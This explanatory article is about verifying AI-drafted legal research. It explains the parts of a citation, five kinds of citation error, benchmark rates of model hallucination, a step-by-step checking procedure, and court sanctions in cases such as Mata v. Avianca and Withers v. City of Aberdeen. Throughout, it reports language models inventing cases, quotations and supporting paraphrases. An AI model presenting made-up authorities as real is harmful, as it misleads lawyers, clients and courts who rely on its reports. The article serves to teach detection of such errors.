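# Checking AI-generated legal research: how it is done, whether it saves time, and why it gets worse under volume

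## What legal research must get right and what checking means

Legal research means finding the law that governs a question and recording where each rule comes from. Lawyers now give part of that work to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can draft several pages of legal analysis in minutes. Some of what a model writes may be false, and the lawyer who uses it is responsible for the mistakes. Someone has to check the draft before anyone relies on it, which uses up part of the time the model saved.

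Legal research usually goes into a research memo or a brief. A research memo is an internal document that answers a question for a colleague or client, such as whether a claim has come too late, and should set out the law on both sides. A brief goes to a court and argues for one side. Both rely on authorities, which are the cases, statutes and rules a lawyer cites to support a legal statement. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones, so a statement about the law carries little weight until the reader can see which court made it and where.

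### A citation taken apart

An American brief might quote the federal judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, like this:

Lawyers must check what they file because existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys to ensure the accuracy of their ..." *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 448 (S.D.N.Y. 2023).

| Part | In the example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
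| Proposition | Lawyers must check what they file | The point the brief wants the case to support |
| Quotation | The words in quotation marks | What the judge wrote, word for word |
| Case name | *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* | Who sued whom |
| Reporter reference | 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 | The decision starts on page 443 of volume 678 of the *Federal Supplement*, third series, a published collection of federal trial court decisions |
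| Pincite | 448 | The page that carries the quoted words |
| Court and year | S.D.N.Y. 2023 | The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York |

A citation doesn't include the holding, meaning what the court decided as opposed to what it said in passing, so a reader has to open the decision to find it. Castel decided, among other things, that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and that a $5,000 penalty was warranted. The gatekeeping sentence comes from the opening paragraph, before those rulings. A lawyer can fairly quote it in a brief, but writing that the court "held" it would overstate what the court decided.

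The citation also doesn't show whether the decision is still good law. Lawyers check that with a citator, a service that shows whether later decisions have overruled, limited or followed a case. On Westlaw, a subscription database, *Mata* carries a yellow flag because a federal court in Wyoming distinguished it in February 2025, meaning that the court found its own case different in some way that mattered. *Mata* is still good law, but it would not be if a higher court had overruled it.

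*Mata* also made the problem famous. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply with ChatGPT. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it and filed it on 1 March 2023. Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the cases it cited. When the court ordered copies, the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up, and they only began to admit the truth in late May. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, owed jointly, and said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth early.

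### Where the text comes from

A chatbot working on its own writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next, and it produces reporter references the same way. The model has processed many references made up of a volume number, an abbreviation and a page number, so it can produce a new one in the right format whether or not there is a decision at that page. Output that states something false or unsupported as fact is called a hallucination.

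Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead. The software searches a collection of legal documents and gives the model the question along with the passages it found, which the model uses to answer. This makes the cited cases more likely to exist, but the search can return the wrong case, and the model can misstate the right one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of such tools at 17% to 33%.

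A research agent repeats that loop many times. The model runs a search, reads the results, searches again, opens decisions, and may look up its own citations before it delivers a memo. An ordinary chatbot can work similarly once a user connects it to a database. The non-profit Free Law Project offers such a connection to CourtListener, its free collection of court opinions. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) says that an assistant with this connection "looks up real cases instead of guessing".

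In all of these designs a model writes the final sentences, and it writes false ones as smoothly as true ones. The main fake decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real appeal judges and bore a docket number. Castel, in *Mata*, acknowledged that the invented decisions had some traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions", although a close reader would see that the legal analysis in *Varghese* was "gibberish". Other fake decisions may not contain nonsense that a reader can spot. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, gave an English court's judgment on two cases, including that of a young barrister who had cited five nonexistent decisions and denied using AI to find them. The court noticed the American spelling "emphasized" and a formulaic style in the barrister's text, which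 are fair grounds for suspecting that a machine wrote it. But they don't help a reader decide whether a case is real, because a model can also describe a real case this way.

### Five ways a citation can be wrong

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the citation errors they found in real court filings into five types, each an error in a different part of the citation.

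The crudest error is citing a case that does not exist. In a Nevada federal case, *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, the second case before the English court and a claim for £89.4 million, a judicial assistant checked forty-five citations and found that eighteen matched no real case.

A mismatched name is a case name attached to another case's reference. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a Pennsylvania lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case. The barrister in *Ayinde* made a similar error when she cited *El Gendi v Camden* as [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). No case called *El Gendi* exists, but the citation is real and leads to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Someone who checked only that the number led to a decision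 would have missed the error.

A wrong pincite gives the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues created one for their test set by changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "at 511". Their court example, *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, involves a missing pincite instead. The Ohio judge warned a lawyer who had given none that the court would disregard citations without them. The warning still shows why a wrong pincite matters, because a judge without the right page number has to search a long opinion for the passage the lawyer relied on.

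A misquotation presents words as a direct quotation from a decision that does not contain them. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* quoted a sentence about the power of courts to "police themselves" from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*, but the sentence does not appear there. Some misquotations barely affect the argument. In the test set, Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words with synonyms that kept the meaning, but the quotations were still false.

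The last type is misrepresented content, where the case exists but does not support the point. A defence lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* told a Pennsylvania federal court that *Blackwell v. Eskin* requires a plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* does not address that subject. In *Zzaman*, an English tax appeal, a man representing himself used AI to write his argument. He cited only genuine cases, but the tribunal found that none of them supported what he said. Statutes can be misrepresented too, although the five types leave them out. The barrister in *Ayinde* presented a choice as a duty, writing that the Housing Act "requires" a council to house someone who is waiting for a review when the Act says that it "may".

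People made all of these mistakes before language models existed, though less often, and careful people still make them. In the appendix to the *Ayinde* judgment, the court wrote that the judge in *Mata* imposed $5,000 on each of the two lawyers and on their firm, but there was a single $5,000 penalty, which they owed jointly. The case is real and the court's reference leads to it, so only someone who opens *Mata* and reads about the penalty will find the error.

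The types can overlap in a single citation. They also differ in what a checker has to do. A name or a number takes a look-up, while a misrepresented case takes reading and some legal judgement. (How often each error occurs is a matter for the next section.)

### What a correct citation can leave out

A brief can pass on all five counts and still mislead. It may accurately describe a real case that a later court has overturned, which only a citator or further research will show. Hicks also reports tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client did not need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, mistakes that can occur even when every citation is correct.

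*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as a fake case or a misstated holding, which a checker can compare with a source. An error of omission is something missing that should be there, such as a controlling case, which the court must follow. One New York judge has complained of "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, such as a brief that omits controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

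Williams, who works for that court, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the research, and that reviewing the output cannot reveal it even in principle. This is a little too strong, because a lawyer who knows the field may notice at once that a familiar case is missing, and tracing the later history of a cited decision can turn up one that the model overlooked. But both methods depend on knowledge from outside the document, which a reviewer new to the subject does not have. An omission can also be a breach of duty in itself. English solicitors must draw the court's attention to relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome, and must not mislead it by omission.

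### The duty to check

Verification means checking output against the sources rather than reading it for plausibility. In *Mata*, LoDuca only read for plausibility. He told the court that he had been "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and he opened none of the cases. This was a failure under existing rules, which already required American lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a court paper.

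The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is national guidance and not itself binding. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Less checking may be enough if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time actually spent instructing the tool and reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved, so the client pays for the checking and keeps whatever saving remains. The lawyer ordinarily may not bill a client for learning to use a tool that will serve other clients too.

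New York's court system adopted a statewide policy, 22 NYCRR Part 161, effective 1 June 2026. The New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) allows lawyers and parties to prepare court papers with AI and advises against requiring them to disclose it. A model rule, which each court may choose to adopt, requires anyone who has used AI to review the paper carefully and check for themselves that it is free of "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Under that rule, the signature certifies that the review took place. The wording covers invented cases and presumably invented quotations. It does not clearly cover a real case cited for the wrong point, and it does not cover omissions, although New York's older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments still apply. Florida has gone further with a rule change, noted by UNC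 Law Library, that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist "and are accurately cited".

In England, Sharp said that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. The judgment names the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* did when he used his client's without verifying it. In *Ayinde* the fake citations were the barrister's own, and the court made no finding on whether they came from AI. The law centre that instructed her had no practice of checking counsel's citations. The court referred its solicitor to the regulator, calling the steps he took after the other side's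 warning inadequate. The tribunal in *Zzaman* had suggested that better prompts could reduce the danger, for example by asking the tool not to answer when unsure. The court doubted that this instruction helps much and called checking against an authoritative source the critical safeguard. It also said, in June 2025, that free chatbots cannot do reliable legal research. That may stop being true, but the duty to check does not depend on it.

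### Appropriate reliance

None of these instruments explains how much checking is enough. Researchers who study how people work with machines call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams points out that this depends on two rates, how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output. If a memo has twenty citations and two are bad, a lawyer who files it unread accepts all eighteen good ones but catches neither bad one, while a lawyer who throws it away catches both bad ones but loses the use of the eighteen good ones.

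Opinion 512 assumes that lawyers can find a sensible place between those two, checking more where a tool is weak and less where it is strong. To do that, they would need to know how often the tool fails at the task, how much harm a failure does, and how likely a reviewer is to notice it. Williams's central complaint is that nobody has assembled this evidence for legal work. The existing studies mostly measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, and their methods differ too much to compare the results. The complaint seems fair, and the lack of evidence affects time as much as safety, because a lawyer who does not know where errors are likely has to check everything.

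### What courts have caught

The best-known count of failures is a public database of AI hallucination cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The entries are legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other hallucinated content. Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings. It includes an error only if somebody noticed it and a court or tribunal wrote about it, so it is more likely to include invented cases than subtle misreadings, and it includes almost no omissions. Most entries involve people without lawyers, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

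The total has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them written in 2025. The pace now seems to be slowing. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. But in data that ran to late 2025, Liu and colleagues found that fabricated citations in filings were still rising, with no steady improvement from one ChatGPT model to the next. Some of the recent fall may also be due to delay. The 2026 quarters and the earlier 712 add up to 2,102, about 230 short of the current total, which suggests that older decisions keep being added late and that the counts for the newest quarters will grow.

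## Checking an AI-written research memo step by step

How closely a lawyer should check a memo depends on how many errors it probably contains and where they probably are. Researchers have measured both, but some count bad citations and others count bad answers, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

### How many errors to expect

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the free default. They based the tasks on court filings that contained AI-invented citations, writing prompts that might have produced them. The models generated more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked for each one in CourtListener and Westlaw. A citation failed if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

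About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models failed. The rate dropped to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a memo with twenty citations would contain 1.3 bad ones on average. If errors fell at random, about three such memos in four would contain at least one, compared with roughly one in five at the 2024 rate. Real errors probably cluster in unfamiliar areas of law, so more memos would be clean and the rest would have more errors each. These failure rates are minimums because they leave out misquotations, wrong pages and real cases cited for the wrong point.

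Newer models cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, compared with 105 for one of the GPT-4o models. An obscure case may suit the client's facts better, but a lawyer is less likely to know it and has to look it up.

The best-known hallucination rates for commercial legal research products, 17% to 33%, come from Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?* They put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had both promised in their marketing that their tools would avoid hallucinations, and read the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Other authors still quote the range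 in the present tense, but it describes the products of early 2024.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, is a stricter test and closer to a real memo. Fifteen practising American lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 open-ended questions, each with a reference answer and a list of, on average, nine points that a correct answer must contain. Thirteen AI models researched the questions as agents, with web search, access to CourtListener and up to three hours per question. Under the main measure, "all-pass", an answer scores only if it covers every point on the list and every source it cites checks out.

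Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 42.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini came last with 12.6%. With partial credit, scores ranged from 68% to 86%, so a typical answer was largely right but lacked something the lawyers considered necessary. The omission was often serious. On 29.5% of questions, the models missed a point from the group the lawyers had weighted most heavily, which includes the central conclusion. Only 4.3% of runs produced an answer that covered every point and failed solely because of a bad source. Someone who checked only the links would therefore have found the fault in about one in seventeen failed answers.

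The grader was itself a model, GPT-5.4. In a trial on 341 individual points, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87.4% of the time, slightly more often than the lawyers agreed with one another.

When Drozdov and colleagues took the search tools away, the all-pass rate fell by 22.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell to 8.7%. So it helps to ask, before checking a memo, whether the model could search case law while writing it.

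Scores have risen since. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the live ranking of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 55.29%. These percentages are consistent with a subset of 208 questions, in which case Gemini leads by one question. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75% there, so the subset seems about as hard as the full set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, just below the older GPT-5.5, so newer models don't always score higher. Even the best model leaves out or gets wrong something necessary in more than four out of ten answers.

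The area of law matters too. All the models in the ranking together averaged 48.8% on 30 health law questions and 15.9% on 22 family law questions. These are small samples, but the gap is wide enough to justify more suspicion of a memo on child custody than of one on hospital regulation.

Web search also changes which errors remain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checked individual claims against the sources that models cited for them. On legal questions, 33.0% of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed, as did 35.6% of those from GPT-5.2. In every field tested, unsupported content was far more common than wrong references. On questions about scientific papers, web search cut GPT-5.2's wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved more, but its unsupported content, at 29.5%, was still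 four times as common as its wrong references. If legal memos follow the same pattern, a memo from a tool that searches will usually pass the quick checks, and a checker will find most of its errors only by reading the cited sources.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, since nobody needs to hunt for a quotation in a case that does not exist.

| Check | What to open | What it catches | What gets past it | Effort compared with the check before |
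|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A case-law database | Invented cases | A real reference under the wrong name | The lightest check |
| Do name and reference match? | The top of the decision | Names attached to another case's reference | Anything wrong in the text | Barely more |
| Are the quotation and pincite right? | The cited page | Altered or invented quotations, wrong pages | Genuine words used for the wrong point | Several times more |
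| Does the holding support the proposition? | The whole decision | Misrepresented cases | A later court's change of mind | The biggest jump |
| Is it still good law? | A citator | Overruled or reversed cases | Cases the memo never mentions | Usually less |
| What is missing? | A fresh search | Omitted authorities | Whatever the new search also misses | The most, with no natural end |

Suppose that a memo for a client in New York contains this passage:

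A federal court must fine a lawyer who files an invented case, even if the lawyer believed the case was real. Existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys to ensure the accuracy of their ..." *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 448 (S.D.N.Y. 2023).

Everything after the first sentence is genuine.

### Does the case exist?

The checker types 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 into a case-law database to see whether a decision comes up. Subscribers can use Westlaw or Lexis, and anyone can use CourtListener's free Citation Lookup. Citation Lookup takes one citation at a time, as Hicks explains. If someone pastes in a paragraph, it looks up only the first citation it finds. For the passage above, a decision comes up.

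A citation that a database can't find may still be real. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. If a model produces a hundred citations and invents seven, and the other ninety-three resemble those in the briefs, CourtListener will also fail to find about nine of the real ones, so most of the citations it can't find will be real cases. Before calling a case invented, the checker should try a second database and search for the parties' names and the docket number.

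Asking the same chatbot whether the case is real doesn't verify it. Fan and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. They suspect that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, which are part of its input for each new reply.

### Do the name and the reference match?

The decision is already open, so comparing its heading with the citation takes only a glance. The name, the court and the year should all agree. In the ChatGPT experiment, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348. There is a decision at that reference, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

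A mismatch can be a simple typo. In the briefs from before ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues found "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and volume 216 for volume 276. If correcting a letter or digit brings up the right case, the checker can fix the citation. If the reference leads to an unrelated case, a search by name may still find the one the memo needed. If that search also fails, the checker has to remove the citation and either find a new source for the proposition or remove the proposition too.

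*Mata* passes. The heading gives the same parties, the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York and the year 2023.

### Are the quotation and the page right?

The quickest way to check a quotation is to search the decision for a distinctive four- or five-word phrase from it, then compare the whole sentence word by word. If the search finds nothing, a shorter phrase may work, because scanned text often contains stray characters and lawyers put square brackets around words they have changed.

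Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a real filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a New York federal decision on who should pay for producing electronic evidence, for a statement that counsel's duty to supervise "is nondelegable". The case exists and the reference is correct, but those words are not in the opinion. They resemble principles that the court discussed over a series of decisions in the same dispute, so a lawyer who knows the area might accept them from memory. The checker therefore has to look for the quoted words in the opinion itself.

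Wrong pages are easy to miss for a similar reason. Verma took a correct citation to a securities case about one of Donald Trump's casinos and changed the page from 364 to 371. The quotation is about reading a company's statements in context, while page 371 describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. Both passages deal with what the company told investors, so the wrong page looks relevant. GPT-5 accepted the wrong page and invented a supporting paraphrase.

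Some free copies of decisions can't be used to check whether a quotation is on the cited page. Of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' checking software retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Page numbers often come from commercial publishers, so the checker may need a subscription database or a law library. If the quoted words are on a different page, correcting the page number is enough. If they appear nowhere in the decision, the checker must remove the quotation marks and should be more suspicious of what the memo draws from the case.

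Checking a quotation against the page takes several times as long as reading a heading, but it is still mostly comparison. If the memo paraphrases instead, the checker has to read the page to see whether it supports the paraphrase, which takes longer and requires some legal judgement.

The quotation in the example is exact, and page 448 is the right page. By now the citation looks perfect.

### Does the holding support the proposition?

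The checker now has to read *Mata* to see what the court decided and on what facts. Before reading, it helps to split the memo's proposition into its two claims, that a court *must* fine the lawyer and that an honest mistake is no defence.

Page 448 supports neither of them. The quoted words are about lawyers' duty to make sure their filings are accurate, and don't mention penalties or what the lawyer believed. Later in the decision, Judge Castel fined the lawyers after finding that they had acted in bad faith. The decision therefore doesn't support the memo's sentence. It shows that a court may fine lawyers who act in bad faith over invented cases, but not that a court must fine a lawyer who made an honest mistake, and the finding of bad faith is evidence against such a rule.

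Someone who read only page 448 could easily have accepted it, because a "gatekeeping role" sounds strict. The quotation makes the passage look precise but doesn't support the part the client would act on.

A sentence can also appear in a decision without being the court's view. Judges usually set out each side's argument before ruling on it, and a dissent may be longer than the majority opinion. Even an accurate account of a ruling can mislead if the memo uses it in the wrong setting. *Mata*, for example, is a trial court decision, so it does not bind a judge in another case. The central argument of *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) is that whether an authority supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. The stage is probably the easiest to overlook. When a court refuses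 to dismiss a claim at the outset, it assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that such claims succeed.

Careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a citation supports the text around it. When Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge this, all three agreed on nine out of ten citations from court opinions and eight out of ten from briefs. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a checker needs a third verdict, "supports part of this", as well as yes and no. In the *Mata* example, the checker would keep the case and rewrite the sentence.

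This is the largest jump in effort so far, because a decision can run to dozens of pages and searching is little help. A checker can save some reading by starting with the citations that the memo's conclusions depend on. Verma found that about 70% of citations in opinions and briefs use a case as direct support for a legal rule. The rest give a case's earlier history, background or a contrary view, and most of them need less reading.

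A memo from a reputable legal database needs this check too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court examined filings by someone who had copied statements of law from Westlaw's AI and admitted not checking them.

Statutes and court rules need the same checks. The checker opens the current official text, confirms that the provision exists, compares the wording, and then reads the surrounding definitions and exceptions. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's tool, it cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as stating that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to excuse a missed one. The claim was probably also wrong, because the Supreme Court had held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional.

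### Is it still good law?

A case can pass every check so far and still have been overruled. In another example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law. *Casey* is a real case and did set out that test, so reading it would only have confirmed the answer. But the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

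The checker finds this out from a citator, such as KeyCite on Westlaw or Shepard's on Lexis. A warning flag shows that a later court has done something with the case, and the checker has to open the later decision to see what. The yellow flag on *Mata* turns out to be harmless. The checker has to read the decision behind a red flag too, because the court may have overruled the case only on a point the memo doesn't rely on.

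Checking a case in a citator takes far less effort than reading the decision if the case has no warnings, but it can take longer if the case is famous and has many critical mentions. A checker with a subscription might reasonably run the citator before reading the decision, to avoid studying a case that is no longer law.

People without a subscription have a harder time checking whether a decision is still good law, because CourtListener does not show this. Free Law Project is building a free citator and, as Hicks reports, testing it with the help of more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until it is ready, people can use a law library or search for later decisions that mention the case. That search can miss a change made by a new statute, as can a citator if no court has yet connected the statute with the case.

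*Mata* passes this check, although the sentence that cites it has already failed. The citator shows only that the decision still stands.

### What is missing?

All the checks so far start from something in the memo. If a memo cites twelve cases, checking all twelve won't reveal a thirteenth that it should have cited. Williams argues that a checker who is new to the field has to redo the research to find it. The practical problem is how to redo enough of the research without redoing all of it.

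Omissions can be very common. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states, such as whether a state has a particular programme, and compared the answers with a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the survey. Westlaw's tool found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. A memo's list of authorities may therefore omit most of the relevant ones or, if it is long, mix them with many irrelevant ones.

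The government lawyers had also missed some states, even though a team of them spends more than six months on the survey. The survey listed ten states with programmes that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business, or with laws allowing such programmes. STARA, a research tool built at Stanford, found nine of the ten and five more that the lawyers had overlooked. Afane and colleagues corrected the answer key only when scoring STARA, so the commercial tools' scores may be somewhat off. A person doing a fresh search will also miss things, but not necessarily the same things as the model.

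To keep the search independent, the checker should write the question from the client's facts rather than the memo, because searching with the memo's phrases tends to turn up the cases it already cites.

**The controlling court.** The checker first searches for decisions that bind the court where the case will be heard. A federal trial court in New York is bound by the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. A search for decisions on lawyers who file invented cases should turn up *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 Second Circuit decision that quotes *Mata*. A memo that relied on *Mata* alone would miss this binding decision and cite only a trial court decision, which is persuasive but not binding. The checker could also find *Park* by looking up *Mata* in the citator, which lists later decisions that cite a case.

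Recent decisions usually cite the older ones that matter, so the checker can compare the cases cited in two or three of them with those in the memo. If the recent decisions all rely on a case the memo never mentions, the memo probably has a gap. The checker should also search for decisions issued since the memo's newest authority, because a model can miss a decision that came out after its training or that its search tool has not yet indexed.

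**Contrary authority.** The checker searches for decisions that contradict the memo's proposition, in this case ones where courts refused to fine a lawyer for an honest mistake. In New York, this search finds Second Circuit decisions that require bad faith before a judge fines a lawyer on the judge's own initiative. Castel applied that rule in *Mata*. If time is short, this search probably deserves most of it. Drozdov and colleagues found that models fully answered 20.4% of questions that involved combining or reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the rest, and every model did worse on them. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average.

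The fresh search takes more effort than any other check, because it repeats part of the work the model was supposed to save. It has no clear end, but the checker can reasonably stop when new searches in the controlling court return only cases that the memo already cites or that the checker has already ruled out, though this doesn't prove the memo is complete. For comparison, each question in *Legal Research Bench* took about four hours of lawyers' time to write, answer and review, and the model answers relied on about six sources each.

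In the example, the checker would rewrite the sentence to say that a court may fine a lawyer who acts in bad faith, move the pincite to the page of *Mata* with that finding, and add *Park v. Kim*.

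## How lawyers check in practice and why checks fail

It is hard to find out how many lawyers do all of those checks, because surveys record what people say about their own habits and court orders record what lawyers admitted after someone caught them. Neither is based on watching a lawyer check a memo or on database logs showing how many of the cited decisions the lawyer opened.

### What people say they do

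The surveys Williams cites cover use, policy and training. The share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in the year to 2025, and a later survey put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026. Nearly half of law firm respondents had no AI policy, and most had received no training. Many lawyers have presumably had to work out their own way of checking, but these figures don't show how well they check.

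*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports an anonymous online survey that asked about checking, but its respondents were 380 undergraduate law students in India, not lawyers. About 42% had come across invented cases in AI output several times, 37% occasionally and 21% never. Students who had come across them several times scored an average of 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Just over half of all the students said they cross-checked AI output only "sometimes". Although 81.6% knew that citing an invented case in court could put them in contempt, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

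John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after a bad experience, but accept that their data can't prove it. The reverse is also possible, because a student who never looks up a citation will rarely discover that it is fake. The students with low scores may have come across just as many fakes without noticing. The students were also a convenience sample and rated themselves, and people tend to overstate habits they know they should have.

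Even a sanction doesn't always change a lawyer's habits. In *Bunce* (2026), a Pennsylvania federal case, the court sanctioned a lawyer for citing made-up cases, and the other side later accused him of citing another one.

### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

Court orders give more detail than surveys because a judge can make lawyers explain themselves. One of the most detailed is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), in which Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned all four lawyers, two on each side.

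Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, had sued the city over legal fees. On each side, a lead lawyer from another state wrote the papers. A Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, sponsored the lead lawyer's admission to the case and also signed the papers. In late 2025 the two sides filed three papers that cited six nonexistent cases, four cited by the city's lawyers and two by Withers's. The court could not find the cases, and on 10 December it ordered the lawyers to produce copies. All four lawyers said they learned from this order that their own papers cited fake cases, so apparently neither side had pointed out the other side's fakes.

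Kathryn Williams, the city's lead lawyer, did not verify any of the output of her firm's research software. She was a partner in a Texas firm whose AI policory required lawyers to verify that output independently, and most of the professional courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. She told the court that the software was built for the places where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, but changed her account when Aycock expressed concern. She also said in her defence that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock called this a "stroke of pure luck", quoting another judge, and gave her no credit for it.

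Her local counsel, Mark McClinton, did not see the papers before she filed them. He had let her add his signature to earlier papers that he hadn't read, and she added it to these too. When the court's electronic system notified him of the filings, he still didn't review them.

Withers's lead lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, practised alone and had no AI policy. She drafted with an AI program called First Drafts and did not check the cases it cited. She said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. The local counsel, Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway, discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but did not review the citations. Ridgeway's firm had an AI policy. She did not use AI herself and did not know that Wilson did.

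The court had noticed only the cases it could not find. After its order, Ridgeway had every citation in Withers's filings checked, which also turned up misstatements of law in several other papers, a fake quotation, and a second appearance of one of the invented cases.

Aycock fined Kathryn Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500, and barred both from appearing in her court's district for two years. She fined each local counsel $1,000 and removed all four lawyers from the case, leaving both clients without a lawyer. By then, Wilson had again cited nonexistent cases and statutes, in two papers she filed in a Louisiana bankruptcy court in March 2026, two months after apologising to Aycock in person.

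The Texas firm's policy depended on Kathryn Williams following it, and Aycock's order mentions nobody who would have noticed that she hadn't. Internal controls against fake citations also failed at the law firm Butler Snow. A federal judge in Alabama removed three of its lawyers from a case over five citations that ChatGPT had made up, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

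### No check at all

Most of the lawyers who wrote these filings had checked nothing, and several blamed a lack of time. In *Kaur v. Desso* (Nardacci, 2025), Dennis Desmarais represented a client who faced deportation to India. He had a respiratory infection and lost three working days before his brief was due. He drafted it with Claude Sonnet 4, knowing that AI tools invent quotations, and filed it unchecked. He had considered asking for more time but thought the court would disapprove because his client had asked for urgent relief. The court fined him $1,000, less than usual, partly because of the illness and the emergency.

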